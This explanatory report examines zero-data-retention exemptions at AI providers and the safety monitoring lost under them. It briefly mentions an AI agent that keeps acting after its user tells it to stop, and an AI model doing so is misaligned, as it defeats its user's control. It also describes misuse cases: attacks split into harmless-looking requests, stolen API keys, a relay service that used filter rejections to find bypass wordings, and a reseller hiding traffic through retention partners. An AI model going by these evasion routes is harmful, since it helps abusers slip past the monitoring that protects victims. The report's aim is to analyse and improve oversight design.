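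The hospital's choice of "none" therefore prevents accidental storage, but it doesn't waive a model's requirements. The hospital has to ask its account manager for a waiver. AWS and the model's developer decide together, separately for each account and model. If they approve the waiver, "none" appears in the model's list of allowed modes, which the hospital can check.

This is a good design because the hospital gets an error message instead of discovering months later that AWS had stored patients' messages. But the account setting covers only one AWS region, so the hospital must repeat it in every other region where it uses models. AWS's guide doesn't discuss tuned models, so the hospital should confirm which modes its tuned model allows.

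Without an exemption, the amount of customer data retained for abuse monitoring can depend more on the cloud than on the model. For nearly all OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days of automated checks, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For several of OpenAI's current model families, Google Cloud logs every prompt and response, also for up to 30 days, and its employees may read flagged prompts. Both platforms offer exemptions, but Google Cloud's require the model developer's approval.

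### Data that providers keep under ZDR

An exemption from abuse logs doesn't automatically cover functions that store data for other reasons. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* mostly lists these functions. On supported Gemini models, Google may by default store data computed from a customer's prompts on disk for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, but the customer can turn this off. If a customer lets the model use ordinary Google Search, Google keeps the search queries and related context for up to three days, and the customer can't turn this storage off. A hospital with a Master Agreement would avoid the abuse logs for most Google models but would still have to check each function on the list.

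Anthropic enables its ordinary ZDR separately for each organisation, so a hospital group that set up a second organisation would have to ask again. ZDR doesn't cover some functions. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, for instance, for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them. It rejects most uses of uncovered functions by customers on its HIPAA arrangement, but it doesn't block ZDR customers from using them. A developer could therefore add file uploads to the nurses' tool and start storing patients' records without any warning.

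Anthropic's exception for misuse is also broad. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. Messages about suicide or overdoses seem more likely than most to trigger a flag, so Anthropic could keep the hospital's most sensitive conversations the longest. The strongest Claude models, which Anthropic calls Covered Models, aren't available under ordinary ZDR unless Anthropic expressly authorises it.

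Mistral's *Zero data retention* describes a simpler arrangement. Pay-as-you-go customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR) by giving a "legitimate reason", and Mistral reviews each application and may refuse it. The exemption covers requests that don't need stored data, but excludes files, batch jobs and experimental models. Once Mistral approves a customer, ZDR appears in the customer's privacy settings.

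The table compares the ordinary terms. Special rules for the most capable models may override them.

| | Who can get the exemption | What stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Managed customers and those in eligible programmes, with approval | Storage for abuse monitoring and human review | Automated review; limits on access; a request to restore human review |
| OpenAI | Customers approved through sales | Customer content in abuse logs, with some image exceptions; ZDR also stops some other storage | Automated checks; withdrawal for a named customer and model |
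| Google Cloud, its own models | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default | Prompt logging for abuse monitoring | Storage by other functions |
| AWS | Anyone, for models that allow "none"; others need approval | Lasting storage of prompts and outputs | Automated abuse checks; suspension if the customer breaks the rules or ignores AWS's questions |
| Anthropic | Customers approved through sales | Storage after the response | Classifier results kept; flagged content kept for up to two years |
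| Mistral | Pay-as-you-go customers with an approved reason | Storage after the response for supported requests | Storage by files, batch jobs and other excluded functions |

### Why small customers struggle to qualify

A small company can have very sensitive data and still fail to qualify for an exemption. In *Data Science*, Rahimi (2023) reports that Microsoft refused a financial technology company's request to modify both its filters and its abuse monitoring, giving the reason as "UNMANAGED CUSTOMER". The company had been unable to learn how to become a managed customer, either through a support ticket or from sales staff. A Microsoft employee explained that managed customers appear on an internal list and have an account team, and thought that Microsoft limited the offer to them because modified filters increased the risk of misuse.

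Later refusals used the same word, "Unmanaged". Hussein (2025), in *Managed customers*, received that one-word rejection despite being in Microsoft's start-up programme and having a customer manager. 坂井 (2025), in *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, was told to expect a review of about ten business days but was still waiting after nearly three weeks. A reply in that thread recommended asking the sales team for managed status.

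That advice may no longer work. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a Scottish start-up that had spent a year building a product for sensitive data. Microsoft rejected its request for modified guardrails because the start-up wasn't a managed customer, and added that it wasn't accepting applications for managed status "at this time".

Some of these complaints are not about privacy. Bell wanted to stop the filters from blocking legitimate material, and Hussein wanted to remove them because the model took about 50 seconds to start answering. Microsoft has more reason to be cautious when a stranger asks it to remove filters than when a clinic asks it not to store patients' messages. Rahimi's case is the clearest evidence that the account rule also keeps small firms from getting modified abuse monitoring, and it fits the eligibility rule that Microsoft still publishes.

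At OpenAI, the problem seems to be getting an answer about exemptions. A small European company complained in *Zero Data Retention request path is too unclear and frustrating* that it couldn't find out whether companies its size could qualify. It needed to keep its code in Europe, which requires an exemption under OpenAI's rules. The company tried the contact form four times before it could submit a request, and then received no email or case number.

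*Zero Data Retention (ZDR) request* is Shane's dated record of a similar attempt. Shane's company had promised its clients ZDR and applied to OpenAI for it on 23 May 2026. OpenAI's support staff sent the company back to the sales form it had already used. The company also contacted six salespeople through LinkedIn. By 5 June nobody from sales had replied, and the company was moving its work to Anthropic, where another part of the team already had ZDR running.

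Small customers of Google's Gemini Developer API, which is simpler than its enterprise platform, have had the same trouble. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company can keep prompts and outputs for 55 days by default. Google's documentation said customers could request zero data retention (ZDR) for a project, but in *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API project?* several customers asked how, including a professional firm with confidential client documents and a service that helps teachers assess pupils' essays. Google's representative contacted some of them privately and later pointed people to the same documentation and to the enterprise platform. On that platform, a small customer with the standard online terms would avoid having every prompt stored, but suspicious activity could still lead to 90 days of storage.

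Forum posts overrepresent customers who failed to get an exemption, since those who get one have little reason to post. Some smaller specialist firms do get exemptions. Unified Patents, which makes tools for the legal community, announced that OpenAI had approved it for zero data retention (ZDR) after an individual review. The approval covers specific use cases, so the company presumably can't extend it to a new product without asking OpenAI.

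There are reasonable arguments for limiting exemptions to customers the provider knows. A provider that can't read flagged prompts must rely more on the customer's explanation, so it needs to know who the customer is and whom to call. An account team helps with both. Checking thousands of small applicants would also be expensive, particularly if each spends only a few hundred dollars a month.

But having an account manager is weak evidence that a customer is safe. A large company can employ someone who wants to misuse a model, and a clinic with two doctors owes its patients the same confidentiality as a hospital. Whether a customer has the safeguards suggested to Müller's company would be a better test, and a provider could charge a fee for checking them. Anthropic already lets many organisations accept its standard HIPAA agreement online without speaking to sales, so at least some privacy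 arrangements can work without an account team, though that agreement doesn't include immediate deletion.

For now, a small clinic's best option may be a model that needs no exemption. On Bedrock, the clinic can set its account to "none" and use any model that allows that mode. It would have better privacy than many larger companies get under negotiated exemptions, but it would have fewer models to choose from and would have to check whether any of them could be tuned on the same terms.

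## What safety is lost when logging and human review are switched off?

An exempt customer's requests still pass through the provider's live checks. The provider gives up the stored text and the employees who could read it. Providers use stored prompts and responses to:

- link requests that people make at different times or from different accounts
- run a new detector on old traffic
- clear customers whom a classifier has wrongly flagged
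- investigate an incident and warn the victims
- improve the classifiers

A provider can do some of this without the text by keeping other records, such as the classifier results that Anthropic keeps under zero data retention (ZDR).

### What a count of labels can show

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of a risk that a single exchange doesn't reveal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

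Some invented numbers illustrate how much it helps to look at many requests. Suppose a classifier labels 2% of ordinary requests as suspicious, and 20% of the requests in a hacking campaign. A labelled request is then ten times as likely in a campaign as in ordinary traffic. But if only one account in 10,000 is running a campaign, one label raises the chance that an account is hostile to just one in 1,000. Over 200 requests, the expected numbers of labels are:

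ordinary account: 200 × 0.02 = 4

campaign: 200 × 0.20 = 40

If the labels are independent, an alarm set at 15 would go off for about one ordinary account in 67,000 and miss fewer than one campaign in a million.

The provider needs only a running count for each account to do this, without keeping any text, so a counter recovers this part of the safety lost under an exemption. It could also help against best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as a reason for keeping data. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safety training. If the classifier labels even some of the variations, the count will rise quickly.

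Real customers vary more than the ones in this example. The classifier might flag 20% of a poison control centre's requests every day, and a counter couldn't distinguish the centre from the campaign, although a person could after reading three of the messages.

An attacker can also keep the number of labels per account low by using more accounts. If the campaign spreads its 200 requests over 40 accounts, each account sends five and gets one label on average. About one ordinary account in ten would also get at least one label in five requests, so a single label isn't enough for the provider to act on. It first has to work out that the 40 accounts belong together. It might do that from payment details and network addresses, which it can keep for exempt customers. Similar wording in the prompts could also link the accounts, but the provider can't keep exempt customers' prompts.

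The count also depends on how accurate the classifier was at the time. If the classifier missed a new kind of attack, the count is too low and the provider has no text to recheck.

### Campaigns that looked harmless one request at a time

In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers' software divided each break-in into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

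The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It confirmed that a few of the break-ins had succeeded.

Some of the evidence came from the speed and size of the requests. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote, which indicated that it was analysing stolen files. A provider could record these patterns for an exempt customer too, without reading the messages, and might well notice an operation like this one. But those records wouldn't identify the 30 targets, so the provider could close the accounts but would struggle to warn the victims.

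*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes other people dividing up their work between December 2025 and August 2026. Engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the job across sessions so that no single session revealed what they were building. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but the safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

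A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to get around European export controls. A live check could reasonably have blocked almost none of this. The requests were for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic describes each as mundane. The plan was clearer in the manager's briefings to the bureau's director, which described routing the goods through a third country.

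Anthropic chose to publish these cases while it was defending a policy of keeping more data. They are good evidence that serious misuse can be spread over many harmless-looking requests. They don't show how often that happens, or how much of it a provider could catch with counts and account details alone.

Live checks also limited the help users got in some of the same cases. When someone asked Claude for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, a biological safety classifier blocked every exchange. Another researcher, who was planning experiments on bird flu, had to use Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on its stronger ones blocked this kind of work, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave only limited help. The checks would have blocked the same requests even if nothing had been stored, though Anthropic went on to investigate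 who was behind the grant application.

### Going back to old traffic

Providers sometimes learn what to look for only after the requests have arrived. In 2026 Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. A provider can't run a search like this on text it has discarded, and the labels a classifier assigned earlier are a poor substitute if it wasn't designed to answer the new question.

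Outsiders can also supply the missing information. Researchers at INPACT, through its All Eyes on Wagner project, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Its local coordinator was using Claude to write material for a radio station. Most of the material read like the work of a Central African journalist, so a harm classifier might never have flagged it. If the account had been exempt from logging and human review, Anthropic's investigators would have had little to check the tip against.

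Providers also use past misuse to improve their classifiers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account had done, then updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users. It had also improved its hacking classifiers after the 2025 espionage campaign.

Exempt customers benefit from these improvements, but their traffic contributes much less to them. This matters little while exemptions are rare, because the provider can learn from other customers' traffic. It would matter more if most large companies had exemptions, since attacks on a bank's systems may look different from attacks that individuals run from throwaway accounts. Tuned models could make the problem worse, because if a model has learned an unusual format from a customer's file, a classifier that has never seen that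 format may misjudge it.

Providers don't keep ordinary logs for long. If a provider deletes them after 30 days and discovers a new kind of attack in June, it can't search April's traffic for that attack, whether or not the customer was exempt from logging. An exemption therefore removes the provider's ability to search the customer's last 30 days of traffic, which is valuable but limited.

### Who reads a thousand false alarms?

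Another invented example shows why providers want people to review flagged requests. Suppose ten requests in a million are abusive, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest:

true flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Even with a classifier this good, more than 99% of flags would be wrong. Someone would have to read about 1,010 requests to find the nine or ten correctly flagged ones, which would take about 34 hours at two minutes each.

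If a customer is exempt from logging and human review, the provider's staff can't check flagged requests. The provider could ignore isolated flags and miss most of the abuse, or it could block every flagged request and refuse a thousand innocent ones. Anthropic argues that even as automated review improves, a human reviewer still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

A second AI model can do some of the reviewing, as one already does at Microsoft. If it cleared 95% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, about 50 false flags and nine true ones would remain. That would be a big improvement, and it requires no stored text. But the two models may make the same mistakes, because both work from the same exchange with no other information about the customer. Exempt customers also lose human review in uncertain cases, where it would help most.

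Counting flags per account could reduce the work further if the abuse comes mostly from one. Suppose the million requests come from 5,000 accounts, and one account sent all ten abusive ones. That account would have nine or ten flags, while the average account would have 0.2, so the provider could find it without reading anything. If ten different accounts sent one abusive request each, the counts would be almost useless, and somebody would again have to read the flagged requests.

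### How Microsoft traced a trade in stolen access

In late July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the customer, so anyone who has the key can make requests in the customer's name.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and built a service around them. A user typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, and a relay server passed the request to Microsoft with a stolen key. When Microsoft's filters rejected a description, the program reported the rejection, which helped the group work out how to get around the filters. The service's users generated thousands of harmful images.

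According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), these included sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. The group also resold access, with detailed instructions. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and got a court order that let it seize a website the group depended on. By February 2025 it had identified four of the main developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

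Live filters couldn't have solved this problem alone, because the group was using them to learn which wordings would pass. At the time, Microsoft stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, except for approved customers who had turned storage off. If the group had stolen a key from one of those customers, Microsoft would have had no stored prompts from that account. It could still have noticed the filter rejections and the unfamiliar network addresses. It would also have had the website, the published code and the group's public chatter, all of which it used in its investigation.

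Logged prompts and responses can quickly show what an intruder is doing. In *When AI Gets Hijacked*, the security firm Permiso describes capturing the full text of both from a campaign that hijacked companies' access to AI models in the cloud. The logs soon showed that the attacker was running a sexual role-playing service for paying users or other visitors to a website. Traffic volume alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not what the attacker was using the models for.

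### An exempt hospital with a weakened model

Tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer's data are harmless, so the effect of an exemption depends partly on which model the customer uses. Suppose the Toronto hospital has tuned a model on Microsoft's cloud and is exempt from storage and human review. The tuned model passed Microsoft's tests but has become more willing to do whatever a user asks.

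A billing clerk with access to the nurses' tool asks it to write fake hospital messages telling patients to confirm their card details. The original model might have refused, but the tuned model complies, and its messages sound authentic because it learned from the hospital's real replies.

The table compares the layers of protection that remain with those of a customer without an exemption.

| Layer | Tuned model without an exemption | Tuned model with an exemption |
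|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | Weakened | Weakened |
| Live content filters | On | On |
| Automated abuse detection | On | May continue while requests pass through |
| Text stored for abuse monitoring | Yes | No |
| Review by Microsoft's staff | Possible if automated review is unsure or unavailable | No |
| The customer's own records | If the customer keeps them | If the customer keeps them |

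The live filters are unlikely to stop the clerk, because a polite request for card details contains no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Microsoft also has a jailbreak detector, but the clerk doesn't need a jailbreak if the model no longer refuses. The lack of jailbreak attempts also removes one of the signals that Microsoft's monitoring uses.

Automated abuse detection might still flag the clerk's requests, because Microsoft's rules prohibit impersonating someone to obtain information and its classifiers screen for content that breaks those rules. If they flag the requests often enough, Microsoft emails the hospital.

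If the hospital had no exemption, a Microsoft employee who opened one of the flagged messages could probably recognise the fraud in a minute. Under an exemption, the investigation depends on the hospital's own records. The hospital can find the clerk quickly if it logs each employee's requests. Otherwise, it knows only that someone has done something wrong, and Microsoft may restrict the nurses' access along with the clerk's.

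The exemption and the tuning each removed a protection that might have made up for the loss of the other, though neither caused the fraud. A provider should therefore be more cautious about exempting a tuned model than an ordinary one, and should test the tuned model's refusals more thoroughly before agreeing. The hospital could help by keeping its own logs and limiting the tool to the nurses who need it.

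### Are vetted customers safe enough?

Defenders of exemptions can reply that the customers who receive them are the least likely to cause trouble. In its complaint, Microsoft described the exemption as suited to sensitive data "where the likelihood of harmful outputs and/or misuse is low", and said that customers had to attest to specific uses. Microsoft knows who these customers are and can sue them or cut them off. Under its customer agreement, they are responsible for their users' violations. Its code of conduct requires customers to oversee their applications, limit what users can do and look for fraudulent users.

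This argument is strong because a criminal who can open an account with a false name and a stolen card has little reason to spend weeks with a sales team that asks what the account is for. Many of the people described in Anthropic's 2026 report used throwaway accounts, resellers and VPNs to hide who they were.

Vetting also weakens the case for reading the logs. In the example with a million requests, suppose exempt customers send one abusive request instead of ten. The classifier would still produce about 1,000 false flags, so employees would have to read about 1,000 innocent messages, perhaps from patients or legal clients, to find one case of abuse.

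However, vetting covers only the company that signs the contract. Other people can send requests in its name.

#### Stolen credentials

In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals who had broken into a company stole a key to its Claude account and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its traffic blended in with the rightful owners' own.

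Someone who steals a vetted customer's API key also benefits from that customer's reputation. Anthropic calls this "cover", because the provider attributes the thief's activity to the key's owner. Vetting the hospital carefully does not stop someone in another country from using its key. If the key also works for a tuned model with weak refusals, the thief gets a model that refuses less than the public one and may repeat pieces of patients' messages.

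Anthropic argues that theft of business credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A provider can do some of that monitoring without reading requests, for example by noticing that a Toronto hospital's key is suddenly busy at three in the morning from an address in another country. The hacktivist's method was designed to make this harder, and an attacker who routes requests through a server in Toronto during office hours might look normal in everything but the content of the requests. Anyone who could read them would easily notice that a nurses' tool had started writing code to break into websites.

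Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed attackers with stolen cloud credentials checking whether an account on Amazon Bedrock was recording its prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes attackers who make the same check and start using the models if logging is off. It also cites costs approaching $100,000 a day for some victims.

Those settings control the customer's own logs, not the provider's abuse logs, so this isn't evidence that thieves seek out customers with exemptions. It does suggest that a customer with an exemption should be reluctant to turn off its own logging too, because then neither company would have a record of what a thief asked for.

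Protecting credentials better would reduce the problem without giving the provider any text. Microsoft advises customers to replace keys with a sign-in system that gives each user or program only the access it needs. Customers who still use keys should regenerate them regularly. A provider could reasonably make the sign-in system a condition of an exemption.

#### Insiders and customers' customers

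An employer may be better than the provider at catching misuse by its own staff. Many companies already monitor employees for insider threats, as customers have told Anthropic. The hospital knows that a billing clerk has no reason to write to patients about their medication, while a reviewer at Microsoft may not know who sent the request. The vetted-customer argument is therefore fairly strong when the risk is an ordinary employee, provided the hospital keeps records and someone looks at them. It is weak if the insider manages those records or the company's owners are responsible for the misuse.

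Customers who resell access are a harder case. The grant application on the chikungunya virus came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a ZDR service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's users kept reaching Claude "through ZDR partners". Anthropic hadn't vetted these users, even if it had vetted the partners carefully.

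This is the clearest published example of someone using ZDR to avoid detection. It is only one case, and the company that reported it was arguing for retention. A provider could respond by denying exemptions to resellers, or requiring them to identify their customers, without taking ZDR away from a hospital that serves only its staff.

Vetting also can't prevent a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI gives the example of an AI agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. An honest customer might not notice, and the provider may need to see several steps together to recognise what happened.

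### Nobody has published the comparison that matters

The obvious way to test the vetted-customer argument is to compare misuse rates for exempt and ordinary accounts. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI don't give those rates in their reports on these cases or their descriptions of the exemptions. Anthropic's figure of 832 banned accounts isn't enough to calculate them, because a rate also requires the total number of accounts of each kind.

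Even a published rate of detected abuse could mislead. Suppose ten in every 10,000 accounts are abusive among both exempt and ordinary customers. If the provider catches eight of the ten ordinary accounts but only four of the ten exempt ones, exempt customers will appear twice as safe because they are monitored less.

Providers could make a fairer comparison from records they already hold. Anthropic, for instance, could publish how often the same classifier flags exempt and ordinary accounts in the same industry, without reading or storing any more text. Flags aren't confirmed abuse, but a large difference between the groups would be informative. A provider could also run harmless simulated attacks from test accounts of both kinds and count how many its monitoring catches.

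## What happened when Anthropic ended zero retention for its strongest models?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from both for 30 days. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is open only to approved partners. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could still use it with older Claude models but not with the new ones. In the dispute that followed, companies had to decide how much confidentiality they would give up for a more capable model.

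### A rule that followed the model

Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as published that day, explains that some misuse can only be detected by looking across many requests. The policy applied wherever Anthropic offered the models, so a company couldn't avoid it by buying Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic would keep the text for at least 30 days, then delete it automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer.

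Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their prompts. According to Anthropic, the change affected only organisations that had arranged zero data retention, presumably those that care most about confidentiality. Each platform handled the change differently.

| Platform | Where the customer turns retention on | Who holds the retained text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, bought from Anthropic | Each workspace | Anthropic |
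| Claude Platform on AWS | Each workspace | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | The account or a project | Anthropic under the June rule; AWS now |
| Google Cloud | The customer's Google Cloud environment | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Each Azure subscription | Not specified on Anthropic's page |

Customers could limit the effect by separating their work. A hospital could use Fable 5 in one workspace for software development and keep its patients' messages in another, with an older model and zero data retention. On Microsoft's cloud, it would need a second subscription to do this.

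By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and see records of access. According to Forrester, Anthropic also promised to use the data only for safety and not to train models on it.

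These are good protections against a curious employee, but they don't help a company that has promised its clients that no provider will hold a copy, and they don't stop a court from ordering Anthropic to preserve one.

### Why Bedrock customers objected most

Amazon Bedrock had given customers a stronger assurance than zero data retention alone. With every earlier Claude model, prompts and responses stayed inside AWS, and Anthropic never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* credits this guarantee with getting Bedrock through companies' legal and procurement reviews.

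Fable 5 required a new retention mode called provider_data_share, so AWS blocked requests from any account set to "none" or "default". In its launch announcement, AWS warned customers that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary." AWS stated in its June documentation that it would share prompts and responses with Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days.

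With the mode on, AWS shared only Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, even if a hospital also used the older Claude Opus 4.8 in the same project. When Fable 5's safety classifiers declined a request and the customer had Opus 4.8 answer it instead, the answer followed the rules for Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore didn't receive the answer, though its reviewers could presumably see the declined request.

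Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that Bedrock had lost its neutrality and become a "passthrough" to Anthropic. He also criticised the launch. InfoQ reports that AWS released the data-sharing setting at the same time as the models, without warning security teams. A developer could turn the setting on with one command, and AWS logged the change under a different source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms might miss it.

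AWS did let administrators prevent this with an organisation-wide policy that rejected every retention mode except "none". But it described this option in a subsection of its documentation and didn't announce it. Much of the anger was therefore about how AWS introduced the change, and a few weeks' notice would have prevented a good deal of it.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US government export control directive. The suspension was temporary and unrelated to retention. Customers who had already opted in still had the sharing mode on, so InfoQ advised them to restore the old setting.

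### Where retained Bedrock data goes now

The warning that data would leave AWS is out of date, because AWS had replaced the sharing requirement with the aws_review mode by the time Fable 5.1 launched at the end of August. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE's repost of the launch announcement, says that AWS retains the text for human review inside its own boundary and that the model doesn't require sharing data with its developer.

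AWS confirms this in its current documentation, which covers the Fable 5.2 model released in November. AWS now labels provider_data_share "legacy" and says that it shares no customer content with model developers "today". Under the current rule, AWS keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and any human reviewer works for AWS.

AWS is less clear about which requests its staff may read. Its data retention page allows review of "any request" to Fable 5, but its abuse detection page for its European sovereign cloud limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. A hospital should ask which rule applies to its account and where the copy will be stored, because if AWS sends a request to another region for processing, it stores the retained text there.

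Customers who chose the old mode in June can leave it on, since AWS accepts it for every model that needs aws_review. But the old mode gives AWS permission to share their data, so switching would be safer, even though AWS doesn't currently use that permission.

Keeping the text inside AWS removed much of the original objection, because Bedrock customers no longer have to let Anthropic hold their prompts. It may also have made some misuse harder to detect, because if someone splits an attack between Bedrock and Anthropic's own platform, each company now holds only part of the text. The two companies could still exchange warnings or account details, but neither could read all of the text.

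### How customers and analysts reacted

A German user on Reddit, quoted by InfoQ, called the June rule "a deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. Another user, who had health data and a business associate agreement with AWS, asked how to get one with Anthropic through Bedrock. A third pointed out that keeping prompts for safety checks is different from training on them, though this distinction doesn't help a hospital that lacks the right contract.

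Farris worried that American authorities could demand European customers' retained data, because Anthropic is a US company. AWS is also a US company, so European customers of Bedrock already faced that risk for anything AWS stored. The change extended the risk to text that previously wasn't kept and would now be stored for 30 days.

Forrester saw a possible connection with the US government, noting that the 30-day window matched a White House executive order on how AI companies share frontier models with the government before release. The link seems weak, because by Forrester's own description the order concerns models, not customers' prompts. More usefully, Forrester warned that any software vendor could start using a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the change. A clinic that had never heard of the retention rule could find its drafting tool subject to it.

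Some very large companies limited their use of the models. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5, according to CX Today, even while selling the model to customers through Foundry. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report of wider unease about customers' intellectual property, though that unease wasn't necessarily a response to Anthropic's rule.

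We can't tell from these reactions what share of customers refused, because companies that accepted retention had little reason to announce it. Early sales figures wouldn't settle this either, because the models went offline within days, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) recounts. Price also put some buyers off. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* names cost and retention as the two big issues Anthropic had to fix.

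### OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August that covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a passage quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the retention rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but considered the rule essential.

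Five days later OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across requests while the customer controls the stored text or its encryption key. OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, but it said that some recent deployments had forced customers to let a provider retain sensitive content, and it promised its own customers "predictability".

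The two companies disagreed less than the publicity suggested. OpenAI accepted that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping the text. They disagreed about who should hold that text and whether employees should be able to read it. OpenAI promised a more attractive system, but was still testing it with early customers.

The next day Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the required data in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI objected that this wouldn't restore zero data retention, since customers would still have to keep a copy (*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, 2026). This is correct and matters to a company that fears a court order or a break-in. But a bank that mainly objects to another company holding its records would get most of what it wanted.

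Anthropic announced the plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), around 1 September, along with Fable 5.1. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic said it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers and had held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100. At the same time, it reduced by 75% the charge for text that Claude had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

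The customers quoted in the announcement were pleased. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. One professional services partner said the design would let the firm use AI in sensitive areas previously closed to it. Anthropic chose these endorsements, but they are consistent with the earlier complaints. These firms wanted the stronger models and were willing to keep records if the records stayed with them.

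Anthropic also had financial reasons to respond to customers' objections. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing for an expected stock market listing. Non-enterprise subscribers remained under the June rule.

### Retention by default, with a temporary exception

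Anthropic still keeps prompts and responses by default. When it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it added both to the list of Covered Models, which now has six entries. But the November version of *Covered Models* offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the three Fable models for their own internal business applications. The offer excludes the Mythos models. Anthropic's live classifiers keep running under the arrangement, which Anthropic can withdraw, including in response to misuse.

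Limiting the exception to internal use makes sense because people on a life-science platform had reached Claude through ZDR partners. But Anthropic still lets certain products built on Claude offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers.

Anthropic started moving customers to EFS on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Two days later, Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that EFS was in public beta on Anthropic's own platform, both AWS services and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come.

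Anthropic still requires data retention, but some customers can now meet the requirement with storage they control. CX Today's September headline, which said that Anthropic "drops" the requirement, overstated the change. The verb in Bonifacic's (2026) title, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, is more accurate.

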